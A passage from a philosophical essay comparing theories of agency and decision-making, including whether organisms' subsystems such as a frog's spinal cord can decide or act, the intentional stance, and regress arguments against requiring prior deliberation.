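Tyler Burge and Bechtel and Bich all deny that action requires intentions, but they disagree about whether an organism's subsystems can act. In his 2009 account of primitive agency, Burge attributes action only to whole organisms. A paramecium acts when it swims, because the coordinated beating of its cilia moves the whole cell, but digestion inside the cell isn't an action. This preserves the ordinary distinction between what a person does and what happens inside her, such as her stomach digesting lunch.

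Bechtel and Bich count selections by control mechanisms as decisions, so an enzyme or the mechanism that regulates a heartbeat can decide. Their account is useful because it directs attention to where the selection takes place. For example, the description "the frog wiped off the acid" doesn't identify the mechanism that selected the wipe, but an experimenter who asks which one did can find out by cutting the nervous system at different levels.

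A frog can still wipe itself with a leg after an experimenter has destroyed its brain. On Bechtel and Bich's account, circuits in the spinal cord decide which leg to use. For Burge, whether the wipe is an action depends on whether it comes from the frog as a whole, and the frog has lost the organ that normally coordinates its whole body. Pflüger and Lotze argued about whether the cord has a mind, but Burge could disagree with Bechtel and Bich even if everyone agreed that it has none.

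Burge's view fits Lewes's frog with the divided cord particularly well. When only its hind legs made crawling movements, it would be strange to say that the frog was crawling. But Burge must also explain what makes a behaviour come from the whole organism, and this is harder for a paramecium, which has no brain to coordinate its behaviour.

Much of Burge's view is compatible with much of Bechtel and Bich's, because a part can select a movement that the whole organism performs. In *E. coli*, for example, the signalling pathway selects the movement and the whole cell swims. The two views conflict only if the thing that decides must also be the thing that acts.

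Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, suggest a test for which biological systems are candidates for having goals. The test is whether the system could maintain itself and reproduce for some time if it were moved to a random place in its normal environment. A free-living cell, an animal or a colony of bees usually could. A gene moved elsewhere in the nucleus generally couldn't get itself copied, and an organ would need a surgeon to reconnect its blood vessels and nerves.

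By this test, the spinal cord is a poor candidate, which agrees with Burge. But many cells inside the body pass, as do whole insect colonies, so the test doesn't single out organisms. It also identifies what might have goals of survival and reproduction, which need not be what makes a particular selection. For example, a worker ant moved away from her colony won't normally found a new one, yet isolated ants chose between nests in the decoy experiments.

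A group needs more than self-sufficient members to have an ability of its own. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) proposes that an ability can belong to a whole system when the system has learned it through changes in how its parts are related. The slime mould's network of tubes, which past flows have reshaped, is a plausible example. The ants' quorum rule is a less clear example, because the colony didn't learn it from experience.

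### Real agents and convenient descriptions

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that biologists can usefully treat them as if they were. If organisms are agents because of what they do now, an identical organism built in a laboratory would be an agent too. The second claim depends on evolution, because natural selection tends to favour responses that serve survival and reproduction. A biologist can therefore ask what an agent with those goals would do and check whether the organism does it. Okasha told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour, in which case the claim that organisms are agents is true but not new.

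The heuristic has limits even when it works. Treating *E. coli* as if it wanted food leads us to expect that it will swim towards aspartate, but not that it will swim towards methyl-aspartate, which it can't use as food. To predict that, we need to know about its receptors. The heuristic can also mislead. Bourrat and Barron give the example of worker bees, whose role biologists once thought was to serve the queen. This description hid how much the workers collectively control her.

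Daniel Dennett's intentional stance makes Okasha's distinction harder to draw. Taking this stance means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what those beliefs and desires make reasonable. A chess program is often easier to predict this way than from its circuits. Dennett argued that whether we should ascribe beliefs to something can't be separated from whether doing so predicts its behaviour. On this view, we can properly say that the program has a belief without first finding one inside it.

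Block's conversation table would behave like an intelligent speaker, so the intentional stance would predict it well, even though the table never compares two replies. The stance can justify attributing beliefs and goals to a system, but we can't use it to determine whether the system deliberates.

In a 2020 essay, Dennett and Michael Levin wrote that agents need a structure that lets them use information to perform tasks, starting with self-preservation, but need not be conscious, understand anything or have minds. Bourrat and Barron find Dennett's co-authorship surprising, because the essay's language sometimes suggests that goals are real features of cells and not just a useful way to describe them.

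### The regress argument

People sometimes assume that every intelligent act must begin with deliberation. Gilbert Ryle argued against this kind of assumption in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used a similar argument about acting for reasons in 2012. It can be put as follows:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires an earlier act of intelligent deliberation.
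2. Deliberating is itself an act, which a person can do intelligently or badly.
3. So intelligent deliberation requires an earlier deliberation about how to deliberate.
4. That deliberation requires another before it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations before acting.
6. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

If the argument works, some intelligent acts, including some mental acts, don't follow from deliberation. The walker may begin to think about the weather without first considering whether to. A weaker requirement, that she deliberated at some time in the past, would allow for habits she once adopted deliberately, but it would still fail because her first deliberation had none before it.

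Someone could reject step 2 and say that deliberation is something that happens to a person. This would stop the regress, but intelligent action would still begin with something nobody had deliberated about.

Ryle also used a regress against volitions, the acts of will that supposedly turn movements into actions. If a movement is an action only because an act of will caused it, we can ask what makes the act of will an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this objection arguably begs the question, because believers in volitions regard them as actions that need no earlier volition. This reply stops the regress but doesn't explain how the person controls the volition.

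Neither regress shows that a subsystem decides. When the walker starts thinking about the weather because she wants to stay dry, both the desire and the thinking are hers. The standard theory can count this thinking as her action because it requires suitable mental causes, not prior deliberation. Arpaly and Schroeder likewise conclude that people can act for reasons without deliberating, not that parts of their brains have reasons. To conclude from the regress that a subsystem decides, one must also assume that whatever stops the regress is itself a decision.

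Dennett's decomposition of the mind shows why we needn't accept that premise. He proposed explaining an intelligent ability by dividing it among parts with simpler abilities, then dividing those parts further. One part of the walker's mind might estimate the chance of rain, another might recall how much she dislikes getting wet, and another might compare two numbers. Each of these jobs divides into simpler ones, until a switch could do them. The explanation would be circular if a part had to be as intelligent as the whole person, but each level requires less intelligence than the one above.

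The Sokoban network is a small example of how deliberation can consist entirely of steps that aren't deliberation. None of the connections that extend or erase its routes compares two plans, but together they let the network reject one plan in favour of another.

The economist Barton Lipman studied a related regress in 1991. If thinking takes time and effort, a rational agent must decide how much to think about a problem, how much to think about that decision, and so on. Lipman showed that, under certain mathematical conditions, one can define a set of options that already accounts for every level of this regress, so that another level adds nothing new.

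Suppose someone follows the rule "think for one minute, then go with the best answer so far". She applies the rule to the question of which rule to follow, and after a minute her best answer is the same rule. If she asks how she should have answered that question, she gets the same answer again, so she has no reason to keep asking.

A hierarchy of decisions about how to decide therefore need not be contradictory. Lipman's result shows that a theorist can describe an agent as choosing well at every level, even though the agent doesn't go through the levels one by one. But no one has time to make infinitely many decisions before acting, so the result doesn't support the supposition that each intelligent act requires an earlier deliberation.

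### What evidence could settle

Whether spiders act intentionally depends partly on what a theory of intentional action is supposed to explain, as *questions about intentional action* (2009) points out. Spiders act intentionally if the theory should explain movements that an agent guides, but not if it should explain what an agent does self-consciously and deliberately. We can't determine which of these a theory should explain by watching spiders. We can avoid the choice by recognising several levels of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. It lists the activity of Frankfurt's spider as goal-directed but distinguishes it from intentional action.

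The same process can therefore count as a decision or action on one account but not on another. In the following table, Bergstra's account and Bechtel and Bich's account concern decisions, while the others concern actions.

| Account | Requirement | Frog's isolated cord wipes off acid | Walker takes her umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | An intention or similar mental state causes the movement in the right way | No | Yes |
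| Frankfurt | The agent guides the movement | Only if the cord's guidance is the frog's | Yes |
| Burge | The behaviour issues from the whole organism | Probably not | Yes |
| Bechtel and Bich | A control mechanism uses a measurement to select a response | Yes | Yes |
| Bergstra | The choice produces a tangible outcome for others to act on | No | No |

Other disagreements depend on what happens inside the system or on what research achieves. If *Portia* compares two routes before it moves, Frankfurt was wrong to assume that no spider deliberates. If bacteria resolve conflicting signals in ways that their known pathways can't explain, Desmond's claim that they might deliberate becomes more plausible. And if the idea of biological agency leads to successful experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, DiFrisco and Gawne will have to revise their view that it has no research programme.

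It is harder to see what experiment could settle the dispute over subsystems. Suppose researchers traced every neuron involved in the frog's wipe. Bechtel and Bich could call the result a complete account of how the spinal cord decides, while Burge could call it a complete account of how part of a frog moves a leg. Both sides would still predict the same wipe whenever someone applied the acid.
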